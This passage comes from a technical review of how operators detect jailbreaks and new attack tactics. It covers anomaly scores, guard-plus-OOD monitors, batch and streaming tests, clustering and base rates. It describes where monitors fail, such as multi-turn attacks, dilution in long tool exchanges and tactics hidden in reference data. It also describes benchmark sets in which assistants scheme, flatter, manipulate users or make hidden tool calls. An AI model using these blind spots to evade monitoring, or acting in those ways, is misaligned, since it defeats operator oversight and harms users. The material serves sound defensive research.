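(The precision and recall in this table are unrelated to a detector's hit rates.) The three models together give twelve features per prompt. T3 learns which feature values are usual for harmless prompts, using either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. It gives high scores to prompts with unusual values.

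With the support vector machine, T3's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on the six collections of toxic text, far above the plain nearest-neighbour score. No guard model in the comparison did as well, although Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of comments, was slightly better on one collection. Results on harmful requests varied much more. The AUC was 0.96 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 0.86 on JailbreakBench. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts use similar wording, it was 0.58.

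The paper also claims to cut false positives by up to 40 times, but its published figures don't fit its description of how they were measured. It says it measures the share of harmless prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. One figure, from a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, is 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Another, from a test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

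The figures therefore appear to be the share of *harmful* prompts that passed as safe when the threshold let through 95% of harmless ones. If so, T3 missed only 2% of one collection of offensive posts at a 5% false positive rate. This is a strong result, but only about missed attacks, because the false positive rate was fixed in advance.

Even the 5% applies only to familiar kinds of harmless prompts, because the harmless examples in the main tests came from the same collections as the training data. The harmful examples came from elsewhere. One harmful collection consists of tweets, so T3 could score well on it by separating tweets from instructions to an assistant. The near-perfect results on harmful prompts about programming and human resources have the same weakness. The harmless prompts in those tests were general-purpose, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources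 would have done just as well on that topic.

The results across languages need the same caution. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.98 in fourteen languages from a model they describe as trained only on English, and they conclude that harmful text has a similar "geometric signature" in all fourteen. But they don't give a false positive rate for harmless prompts in each language, and T3 would score very well on harmful Turkish text even if it flagged all Turkish text.

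One test does use harmless prompts that look alarming, from a collection called OR-Bench. T3 let through 22% to 25% of the harmful prompts, on the reading above, compared with 15% for the smaller of two Llama Guard models from Meta. But for this test, T3 was trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn a difficult kind of normal use from examples, but not how well it handles a kind that was missing from its training data.

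The recall and coverage features depend on the other prompts in the batch, and neither can distinguish a lone attack from ordinary use. If a batch of *n* prompts contains one attack, and the rest are harmless and resemble the reference set, then a reference prompt and a harmless prompt in the batch are equally likely to be closer to the attack. The chance that a given reference prompt falls inside the attack's ball is therefore *k*/*n*, the same value the paper derives for a harmless prompt. Coverage depends on the same ordering of distances, so it cannot separate the two either.

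The tests used up to 10,000 harmful prompts from one collection, so each prompt could have close neighbours among the others, making its ball small and empty of reference prompts. Removing the recall and coverage features raised the reported error from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. T3's error on one rare attack in live traffic may be closer to this higher range.

Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that safe and harmful text can overlap too much for any method of this kind to separate them. They tested T3 on pairs of better and worse answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, treating the better answers as normal and trying to detect the worse ones. T3 did no better than chance. The two answers in each pair often differed by a few words, and many of the "safe" ones contained profanity. They recommend combining T3 with a method that reasons about intent.

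### Telling malice from novelty

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* predates *Trust the Typical* but directly tests the same assumption. It examines JailDAM, a 2025 detector for models that accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, on harmless examples only. The network reconstructs familiar inputs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

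Hua and colleagues first ran JailDAM in roughly its original setting, where all the harmless examples for training and testing came from one dataset. They then added harmless examples from other fields, including questions about medical images.

| Harmless test examples | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 0.91 | 95% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar datasets added | 0.71 | 57% | 95% |

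JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it no longer separated them well from harmless inputs. The fall in AUC is better evidence of this than precision, which also depends on the share of harmless examples in the test. The critics ran these tests themselves, in a paper that proposes a rival method.

The original setting was easy for other methods too. A plain Mahalanobis score on a model's activations, fitted to 414 harmless examples, reached an AUC of 0.99 there, compared with 0.96 for JailDAM. Hua and colleagues concluded that one harmless dataset is not enough to evaluate a detector. That criticism also applies to most of the evidence for T3, although nobody has shown that T3's performance would decline as much as JailDAM's did. MTK, the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, had a similar problem with prompts from real users.

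The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose is to compare the distance from normal use with the distance from known attacks:

S(x) = D_benign(x) − D_malicious(x).

An unfamiliar but harmless input is far from both the harmless and the harmful data, so the two distances should roughly cancel out in the score. An input near known attacks gets a high score. The team built one version with Mahalanobis distances to the nearest harmless and harmful datasets, and another with distances to the 50th nearest harmless and harmful examples. Both versions use activations from LLaVA, an open model that reads text and images, and both train on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples.

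The test attacks came from datasets or attack types absent from training. The table also includes HiddenDetect, another 2025 detector that monitors a model's hidden states, and a version of JailDAM with the same kind of contrast.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with contrast | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
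| Nearest-neighbour contrast | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis contrast | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

The contrast clearly helped, but even the best false positive rate is far too high for a busy service. The rate also varied over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Hua and colleagues suggest that an operator could set a stricter threshold, but don't report how many attacks their detectors would then catch. The performance of hidden-state detectors can also depend heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, HiddenDetect's AUC was only 0.80.

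A score based on normal use alone raises false alarms about unusual but harmless conversations. Adding a contrast with known attacks can make the score miss new attacks, because it gives a low score to any attack that is far from the known ones and somewhat closer to ordinary conversation. This happened with attacks spread over several messages, each of which looked harmless. Neither version of the method detected these attacks when the training data contained no examples of them.

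### Adding an anomaly score to a guard

An operator can also keep the guard and supplement it with an anomaly score. Feng and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own guards on data that excluded certain kinds of failure, so that those failures would be new to the guards. Existing guards were unsuitable because developers train them on vast collections of safety data, and outsiders can't be sure which attacks are new to a given guard.

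The training set contains 85,164 conversations, each with a label of safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a language model wrote responses with different degrees of harmfulness, and another model judged them. Seven test sets then contain failures that the training set leaves out. Four have unusual prompts:

- **Jailbreaks:** 583 conversations, many with encoded text, irrelevant padding or a fictional setting.
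- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a software function exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a function, for example to send a user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.

The other three pair familiar prompts with unusual responses. In the scheming set, the assistant plans harm in its written reasoning. In the sycophancy set, it flatters the user to an extreme degree, and in the controlling set, it manipulates the user into harmful behaviour. Only the jailbreak set mainly covers user attacks, but the other six are useful for testing whether a score can detect a failure in the response.

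To check the separation, the team used a language model to search samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It flagged jailbreaks in 2.9% of the guard's training conversations and controlling behaviour in 7.8%, though the team attributes most of these matches to the model's errors. The original training data of the guard's underlying language models probably included similar text, but Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less because a guard learns what counts as unsafe from the later, labelled data.

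They combined the scores with a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard's raw scores were much smaller. The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using the seven new failures. It then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The threshold therefore depends on the about 22 highest-scoring of these conversations.

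Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 3. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 1 and passes. If the distance is 110, the combined score is 3.5 and the monitor flags it. But if the guard score is −6, indicating that the conversation is very likely safe, the combined score at that same distance is −0.5 and the conversation passes. An operator could avoid this cancellation by flagging a conversation when either score exceeds its own threshold, but the false alarms from both would then count towards the 1%.

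The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
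| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks. The combined monitor caught about 140 more of the 583 jailbreaks than the guard did. Many of them look odd on the surface, which makes them easier for both scores to detect, so the gain might be smaller for fluent attacks. The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard already caught. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

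The gain depends on the threshold and the model. At a 0.5% false positive rate, average recall rose only from 33.7% to 35.5%, and at 2% it rose from 44.1% to 50.2%. In the paper's comparison of thresholds, the combined monitor's recall at the 1% rate is 44.8%, slightly below the main result. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding both scores made almost no difference (40.4% to 40.8%). The team suspects that its training settings did not suit the larger model.

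Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard with anomaly scores matches a guard 20 times its size. On average, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both scores reached 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The small combination was much better at detecting scheming (43% against 25%) but worse at detecting controlling behaviour (74% against 86%) and the familiar unsafe conversations.

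Only some ways of measuring uncertainty worked. The team trained five guards and took the highest of their scores, hoping the guards would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. Average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the guards made nearly the same judgements.

### Why some failures stayed near zero

Three of the seven failures remained almost undetectable. In the two tool-use sets, this is partly because a few unusual tokens are diluted by a long, ordinary exchange. Averaging the two anomaly scores made detection worse, because perplexity cancelled out most of the gain from Mahalanobis distance on hidden tool calls.

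Insecure code is more puzzling, because the guard's training data contained almost no code. But code is fairly predictable, so its perplexity may be low even for a model fine-tuned on chat. The guard's activations may not reflect the difference either. Feng and colleagues found that conversations of the familiar kinds lay roughly along a line in activation space, from safe to unsafe. They suggest that a network can lose distinctions its training task did not require, so a conversation that is new to a person can still produce ordinary activations.

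Mahalanobis scoring brought the largest relative gains for failures far from that line, such as insecure code, but these gains were tiny in absolute terms. With the largest Qwen2.5 guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

For some of these failures, labelled examples of *other* failures helped more than an anomaly score. The team retrained the guard seven times, each time including six of the seven new failures in the training data and testing it on the one left out.

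| Test set | Original guard | Guard with both anomaly scores | Guard trained on the six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 70% | 61% |
| Missing tools | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Hidden tool calls | 3% | 2% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Scheming | 37% | 51% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Controlling | 83% | 90% | 89% |

Training on one of the two tool-use failures helps with the other because they resemble each other, so those gains partly reflect the benchmark's design. The gain for scheming is harder to attribute to that design, because the retrained guard caught far more scheming than the combined alarms of six guards, each trained on one additional failure. For jailbreaks, the anomaly scores did better than the additional labels. An operator has reason to use both, though neither protects much against insecure code.

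### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also tested how harmless novelty affects the scores. They translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data, and kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
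| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |

This probably happens because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variation in the reference set. Features that represent the language hardly vary in a reference set that is almost entirely English, so a shift in those features adds a lot to the distance, as with the point (0, 3) in the earlier example. All 500 conversations differ from the reference set in the same way, so nearly all of them cross the threshold.

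The guard's 0% false positive rate does not show that it can distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones, because a guard that never flagged anything in that language would have the same rate. It may give low scores to any text in a language that its labelled examples did not cover. MOOD cannot be used to test this in Swahili because it has no harmful conversations in that language, but Wang and colleagues found that several guards missed most or all harmful requests in Bengali.

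Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set widened the definition of normal use and cut the Mahalanobis score's false alarms to 7.6%.

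## Finding a new tactic across many conversations

A fluent attack on an ordinary-looking topic is very hard to detect by scoring a single conversation. But attackers can reuse a tactic, so it tends to appear in many conversations, and an operator can look for the resulting change in overall traffic.

### Why a group can stand out when no conversation does

Suppose harmless conversations have an average anomaly score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and conversations using a new tactic score 1 higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations catches only about 9% of the attacks.

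Now average the scores over a batch of *n* conversations, of which a share ρ use the tactic. If the tactic raises a score by δ standard deviations, the batch average rises by ρδ, while chance moves it by about 1/√n. The ratio of the two is

z = ρδ√n.

With ρ = 5% and δ = 1, z is 0.5 for 100 conversations, a value that often occurs by chance. It rises to 1.9 for 1,500 conversations and 5 for 10,000.

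If the batch contains m = ρn attacks, the same ratio is δm/√n. For a fixed number of attacks, every extra harmless conversation therefore weakens the signal. Seventy-five attacks give a z of 4.3 in a batch of 300, 1.9 in a batch of 1,500, and 0.2 in a batch of 150,000. An operator can therefore strengthen the signal by grouping conversations well, for instance by account or topic, as well as by collecting more of them.

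Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, show that model extraction can be much easier to detect in large groups of queries than in single ones. In model extraction, someone sends a service thousands of queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Each query looks like normal use. DATE, an anomaly detector for text, distinguished single extraction queries from normal ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.495), and a Mahalanobis score reached an AUC of only 0.70. A test on windows of 1,500 queries flagged every window that consisted entirely of extraction queries.

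### Comparing a batch with attack-free traffic

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Leong's monitor, which compares a guard's recent scores with earlier ones, is a simple case with one number per prompt. *Failing Loudly* (2018) studied the general problem of detecting shifts in the data given to machine learning systems. Its pipeline compresses the inputs, then tests for a shift. It is meant to detect the shift from few examples and identify the examples responsible.

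*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies this idea to jailbreaks. It cites Davies and colleagues (2026), who found that jailbreaks refined over many attempts can evade even the strongest defences that check one interaction at a time. The operator records a model's hidden states on a reference set without attacks and then on a batch of incoming prompts. The test returns a calibrated anomaly score for the whole batch and the hidden-state features that differ between the two sets.

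On the llama3-jailbreaks collection, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated the jailbreaks into two groups, prompts with elaborate scaffolding around the request and direct prompts. The two groups lay in nearly perpendicular directions, which contradicts the common view that a model has a single "refusal direction". The same two directions also appeared in harmless prompts, so the directions may reflect how people write prompts as much as whether they mean harm. An expert would still have to read examples from the region the test identifies.

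Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe a similar kind of test in detail. Their method, SPARKER, estimates a function f(x), the logarithm of how much denser the batch is than the reference at point x. Where the two match, f is zero. The test statistic is

t = 2 [ Σ_batch f(x) − Σ_reference w(e^{f(x)} − 1) ],

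where w corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. Suppose the reference predicts 10 conversations in some region and the batch has 30. There, f = log 3 ≈ 1.1, and the region adds 2(30 × 1.1 − 10 × 2), or about 26, to t. A region with the predicted number adds nothing. No individual conversation in the crowded region has to be an outlier, because the test responds to how many there are.

SPARKER builds f from a few bell-shaped bumps that move towards regions of imbalance during training, so analysts can use the bumps' positions to decide where to look. The bumps also repel one another. In a small artificial example with two anomalies, the bumps found both with this repulsion but all settled on the stronger one without it. This would matter if two new tactics appeared in the same week. For calibration, SPARKER repeats the whole procedure on many anomaly-free batches drawn from the reference.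 The p-value is the share of those batches with a larger statistic than the real batch.

### How much harmless traffic a batch test tolerates

The best measurements of dilution come from Liu and colleagues' work on extraction. They convert each query into a text embedding and compare a window of traffic with reference batches using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

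If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.29, the result is 0.04. The result is close to zero if the reference and the window come from the same distribution. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the results of comparing harmless batches with each other, so setting it requires no attack examples.

The table gives the share of windows flagged in tests on fourteen pairs of attack and normal data, with 1,500 queries per window.

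| Method | Harmless windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis, adapted to windows | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

A 95th-percentile threshold would normally flag about 5% of harmless windows. The rate was probably lower because the detector averages each incoming window's score over 20 reference batches, while calibration uses single comparisons, which vary more.

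Larger windows improve detection as much as expected from the formula for z. On five of the pairs, detection at a 5% attack share rose from 1.2% with a 100-query window to 74.4% with a 1,500-query window. At a 10% share, it rose from 4.8% to 93.6%.

These windows were easier than live traffic in one respect. The harmless test queries came from the same dataset as the reference, often from a single task such as classifying film reviews, while many attack queries came from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia text. On a real service, harmless traffic changes too, and with enough data a two-sample test detects any difference, including one caused by a school holiday or a new feature. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) criticises standard tests for such false alarms and proposes a narrower one, which gives each observation an outlier score and checks whether the new sample contains substantially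 more outliers than the reference. This should reduce alarms about harmless change, but it gives up the ability to detect an unusual number of ordinary-looking points, which SPARKER was built to do.

It also helps to set thresholds on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that these thresholds carried over to another collection of real users' prompts better than thresholds set on curated prompts did, although neither carried over exactly.

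But logs of real use contain attacks. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the reference and recalibrated:

| Attack queries in the reference | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attacks flagged | Windows with 10% attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

A window passes the test when its mixture of attacks and ordinary conversations matches that of the reference. If 5% of the reference is attacks, a window with 5% attacks looks normal and one with no attacks looks anomalous. The test can therefore hardly detect a tactic that was already common when the operator recorded the reference, and it may raise an alarm when people stop using that tactic.

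### Testing a stream against the known attacks

A surge in a familiar attack also changes the traffic, so a comparison with attack-free data cannot separate it from a new tactic. Qian and colleagues' detector, Persist-3, compares recent prompts with each known attack source instead, and raises an alarm only when none of them fits. Qian and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Compress the model's hidden representation of a prompt to at most 32 numbers, and measure its Mahalanobis distance from each known source *k*.
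2. Convert each distance into a conformal p-value, p_k = (1 + c_k)/(n_k + 1). Here n_k is the number of held-out calibration prompts from source *k*, and c_k is how many of them are at least as far from the source as the new prompt.
3. For each source, average −log p_k over the last 10 prompts.
4. Take the smallest of these averages.
5. Raise an alarm if the smallest average stays at or above a threshold τ for three consecutive prompts.

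Conformal methods rank a new score among held-out examples, so they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a prompt comes from source *k*, the chance that p_k is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. With 99 calibration prompts, if 4 are at least as far away as the new one, p_k is 5/100 and −log p_k is 3.0. If 40 are, p_k is 41/100 and −log p_k is 0.9. The average under the correct source is about 1, so values near 1 mean the source fits.

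Now suppose there are two known sources, A and B, and τ = 2.

| Average evidence against A | Average evidence against B | Smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No alarm, because B explains the prompts |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Alarm, if the smallest average stays at 2 or more for three prompts |

Common ways of combining p-values, such as the Bonferroni correction, reject if even one source fails to fit, so they would raise an alarm in the first row, where nothing new is happening. The threshold of 2 is only for illustration. Qian and colleagues chose their thresholds using known sources alone, and these were about 2.4 for short streams and 2.6 for long ones.

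Requiring three consecutive crossings removes most chance alarms, which allows a lower threshold. When the team recalibrated for each setting, detection rose from 21% with one required crossing to 47% with three and 52% with four. The average delay among detected streams also rose, from 7.8 prompts with one crossing to 10.0 with four.

Averaging before taking the minimum can raise an alarm when an attacker switches from one known source to another. Suppose the last ten prompts include five from source A and five from source B, and each prompt scores 1 against its own source and 4 against the other. The average is then 2.5 against both, so neither source matches the whole window well. Such alarms are temporary because each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. In 10,640 test streams with a switch between known sources, 507 had their first alarm after the switch, all within 11 prompts.

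### Short memory and long memory

The team compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. At each prompt, SR-DKW takes p_t, the largest p-value across the known sources, after raising it slightly to allow for the limited calibration data. It then updates a running total:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) (1 + λ(1 − 2p_t)),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Any p_t below 0.5 makes the second factor greater than 1. With λ = 0.5, twenty consecutive prompts with p_t = 0.3 bring R above 200. For Persist-3, p-values of 0.3 give an average of only 1.2 however long they continue, so it never raises an alarm.

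In the main test, each stream had 500 prompts from a known source and then 500 from a source new to the detectors. The team used eleven attack methods and four open models, and held out one method at a time. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. After a switch between two known sources, Persist-3 raised false alarms in 0.6% of streams and SR-DKW in 0.3%. Limiting SR-DKW to the last 10 prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, so most of its advantage comes from using a longer history of prompts.

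That memory also has drawbacks. Evidence from before a switch remains in the total, and the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the stream. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, the team used streams from a single known source and increased their length from 40 to 1,000 prompts. False alarms rose from zero to 14.8% of streams for SR-DKW, and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. SR-DKW avoided this in the main test because the team had calibrated it on streams of 1,000 prompts. An operator who lets a stream run for months would have to recalibrate or reset the total periodically.

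The intervals around the detection rates are wide (33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW) because results vary widely between the eleven methods. Qian and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how far a new source lies from its nearest known one. Across the methods, the correlation between that distance and Persist-3's detection rate was 0.98. More data can help when the distance is small. The window needed to guarantee detection grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin by which the average evidence against the best-fitting source exceeds the threshold, so halving the margin quadruples the window. But if a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart. Qian and colleagues describe this evaluation as exploratory because they designed the data split after seeing earlier results. On a second split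 of the same data, Persist-3's detection rate on short streams was 41%, compared with 47% on the first.

### What the monitors add to a guard

Qian and colleagues then added each monitor to two guards, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, which is a newer version of Meta's classifier. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that each combination intercepted.

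| Guard | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gain of 7 to 10 percentage points was measured over 1,729 successful attacks, including some from the known source that opened each stream. The guard should catch those without the monitors, so the gain on the new source alone was probably larger. The monitors escalated an additional 8% to 16% of prompts, and every 100 of these escalations stopped five to eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test replayed recorded prompts for one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and assumed that every escalation prevents harm.

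All these results are also for streams that contain only attack prompts, from one source at a time. A public service receives prompts from several sources at once, and most of the prompts are harmless. A harmless prompt may be far from every known attack source, and Persist-3 would count that distance as evidence of a new source. An operator could use a guard to select the attack prompts, but then a tactic that the guard misses would never enter the stream. Treating harmless traffic as another known source would not solve the problem either, because a single source has to fit the entire window, and a mixture of harmless prompts and familiar attacks might not fit any.

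Mixing several attackers into one stream can cause false alarms even without harmless prompts. When known sources alternated every 5 prompts, Persist-3 raised false alarms on 61% of streams, compared with 2.7% when they alternated every 40. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring one suspicious account, or a group of accounts that behave alike, than the whole service.

### Clustering conversation summaries

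Statistical tests report that a batch has changed, but a person still has to work out what the change is. Clustering starts from descriptions that people can read. Anthropic published an early system of this kind in *Clio* (2024). A language model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. Clio then embeds one of the text facets and groups the vectors with k-means clustering. K-means chooses *k* centres that make

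Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_{c(i)}‖²

small, where z_i is the vector for conversation *i* and μ_{c(i)} is the centre of its cluster. A language model names and summarises each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and move down to "assistance writing a dark comedy". The analyst can also colour and sort clusters by the other facets.

The choice of facet determines whether a new tactic forms a cluster. If the facet is the topic, conversations that use the same framing to ask for malware, fraud and weapons end up in three different clusters. To group them, the operator needs a facet that describes how the user framed the request, separately from what they asked for. WildTeaming clustered tactics in roughly this way.

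An operator could also record the guard's verdict on each conversation and rank the clusters by the share of conversations flagged. If the guard usually flags 0.5% of conversations on a service but flags 10% in one cluster, that cluster would be a good place to look for attacks it missed. Most of the conversations there may share a tactic, with the guard detecting only a few variants of it.

Unlike a two-sample test, a list of clusters has no built-in false alarm rate. An analyst can compare each cluster's size with its past size, but some will grow by chance. If a cluster normally gets 40 conversations a day and its count varies randomly, the standard deviation is about 6, and a count above 59 is roughly three standard deviations above average. With 5,000 such clusters, about seven would exceed 59 each day by chance. Real counts vary more because users react to news, deadlines and one another.

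K-means itself tends to miss small groups. With a million conversations and 5,000 clusters, the average cluster has 200 members. Moving a centre to a group of 30 similar attacks usually reduces the total squared distance less than using that centre to split a large, spread-out cluster, so k-means tends to put the 30 attacks in the nearest ordinary cluster.

### Linking accounts

Many similar conversations may come from a few people with many accounts. Suppose 40 accounts each send 10 prompts that use a new tactic, and the tactic raises scores by one standard deviation. For a single account, z is √10, or 3.2. If the operator tests a million accounts, about 800 would score that high by chance, so 3.2 is not strong evidence of an attack. If the operator combines the 40 accounts, z for their 400 prompts is √400, or 20, which would not happen by chance.

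Account linking tries to find such groups before the test. The operator builds a network of accounts, connecting two when they share unusual behaviour, such as near-identical prompts, the same rare tool settings, or activity that starts and stops at the same minutes. Densely connected groups become candidates for a joint test. Liu and colleagues' definition of a traffic window allows for this, since a window can hold queries from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Their detector uses only the text of the queries, but they list time stamps and account metadata among the signals a real deployment could add.

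One shared trait is weak evidence that accounts are linked. On a service with a million accounts, a trait found in one account in 1,000 will be shared by about 1,000 accounts, which form roughly 500,000 pairs. If the operator requires two independent traits of that rarity, the expected number of accounts with both falls to one. However, traits are rarely independent. For example, students on the same course may send the same assignment from the same network on the same evening.

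Similar behaviour across accounts also doesn't prove that one person controls them. When someone posts a jailbreak template on a public forum, hundreds of unconnected people may paste it within hours. This doesn't affect detection of the tactic, because all their conversations are examples of it, but it matters a great deal if the operator plans to suspend the whole group.

### Privacy limits and delay

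The safeguards that make clustering acceptable to users also hide small groups of conversations. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio instructs the extracting model to leave out personal details, removes clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users, and has another model grade each summary for privacy from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details). If three people a day each try a tactic in one conversation, it would take 17 days to reach 50 conversations, and the minimum number of users could still exclude it. If use instead doubles daily from two conversations on the first day, the total passes 50 on the fifth day.

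Removing identifiers also makes it harder to link accounts, because linking depends on them. An operator who wants to remove identifiers from the summaries and still link accounts has to keep the account data in a separate system with tighter access, and decide what evidence from the summaries justifies opening it.

Summarising also does not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from this kind of summary, and *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of conversation clusters for leaks. Operators therefore have reason to restrict who can read the clusters, even after filtering.

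For statistical tests, the delay depends mainly on how rare the tactic is. Since z = ρδ√n, the number of conversations needed for a given z grows with 1/ρ². Liu and colleagues achieved moderate detection with 1,500 queries at a 5% share. At 0.1%, the same z would require 3.75 million. A service with a million conversations a day would need almost four days to collect them, and the harmless traffic is likely to change by more than 0.1% in that time for unrelated reasons.

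The operator can detect a tactic sooner by testing only part of the traffic. For example, if the tactic makes up 2% of conversations from new accounts, about 9,400 of those conversations are enough. But the tactic may be spreading mainly among older accounts, so the operator needs to test several groupings, each of which produces its own false alarms.

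## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing cases for experts

Whether a detector scores single conversations or whole batches, experts have to read the cases it flags. Their time is limited, so the operator has to decide what score should raise an alarm and which cases experts should read first. Both decisions depend on how rare the attacks are.

### How rare attacks get buried

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them use a new tactic. A detector with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 70 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, or about 100,000, so about one alarm in 1,400 is real. At five minutes each, reading every flagged conversation would take about a thousand people a full working day.

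If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 0.00001, so nearly all alarms are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.07% to 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would raise precision to 41%, with 70 real alarms and 100 false ones.

The argument is well known in computer security from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of its alarms are real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates at least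 ten times too high for his scenario.

He also worried about how false alarms would affect the people who respond to them. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. An expert who labels conversations can probably tolerate a lower precision than a guard on duty, because a label of "harmless" also helps to correct the detector. But if only one alarm in 1,400 were real, the expert would still waste nearly all of their time.

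Precision on a benchmark can hide the problem. *CT0* (2026) reports 98.4% precision and a 14.8% false positive rate for a system that sends ambiguous prompts to a slower classifier. Both figures are possible because about nine in ten of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. If one in 100,000 conversations were an attack, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.006%. The benchmark's harmless prompts were written to resemble jailbreaks, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, but the reported precision still can't be used to estimate precision on a live service.

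### Adding a second stage

A second, slower and more accurate check can remove most false alarms before anyone reads them. For example, it might keep 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
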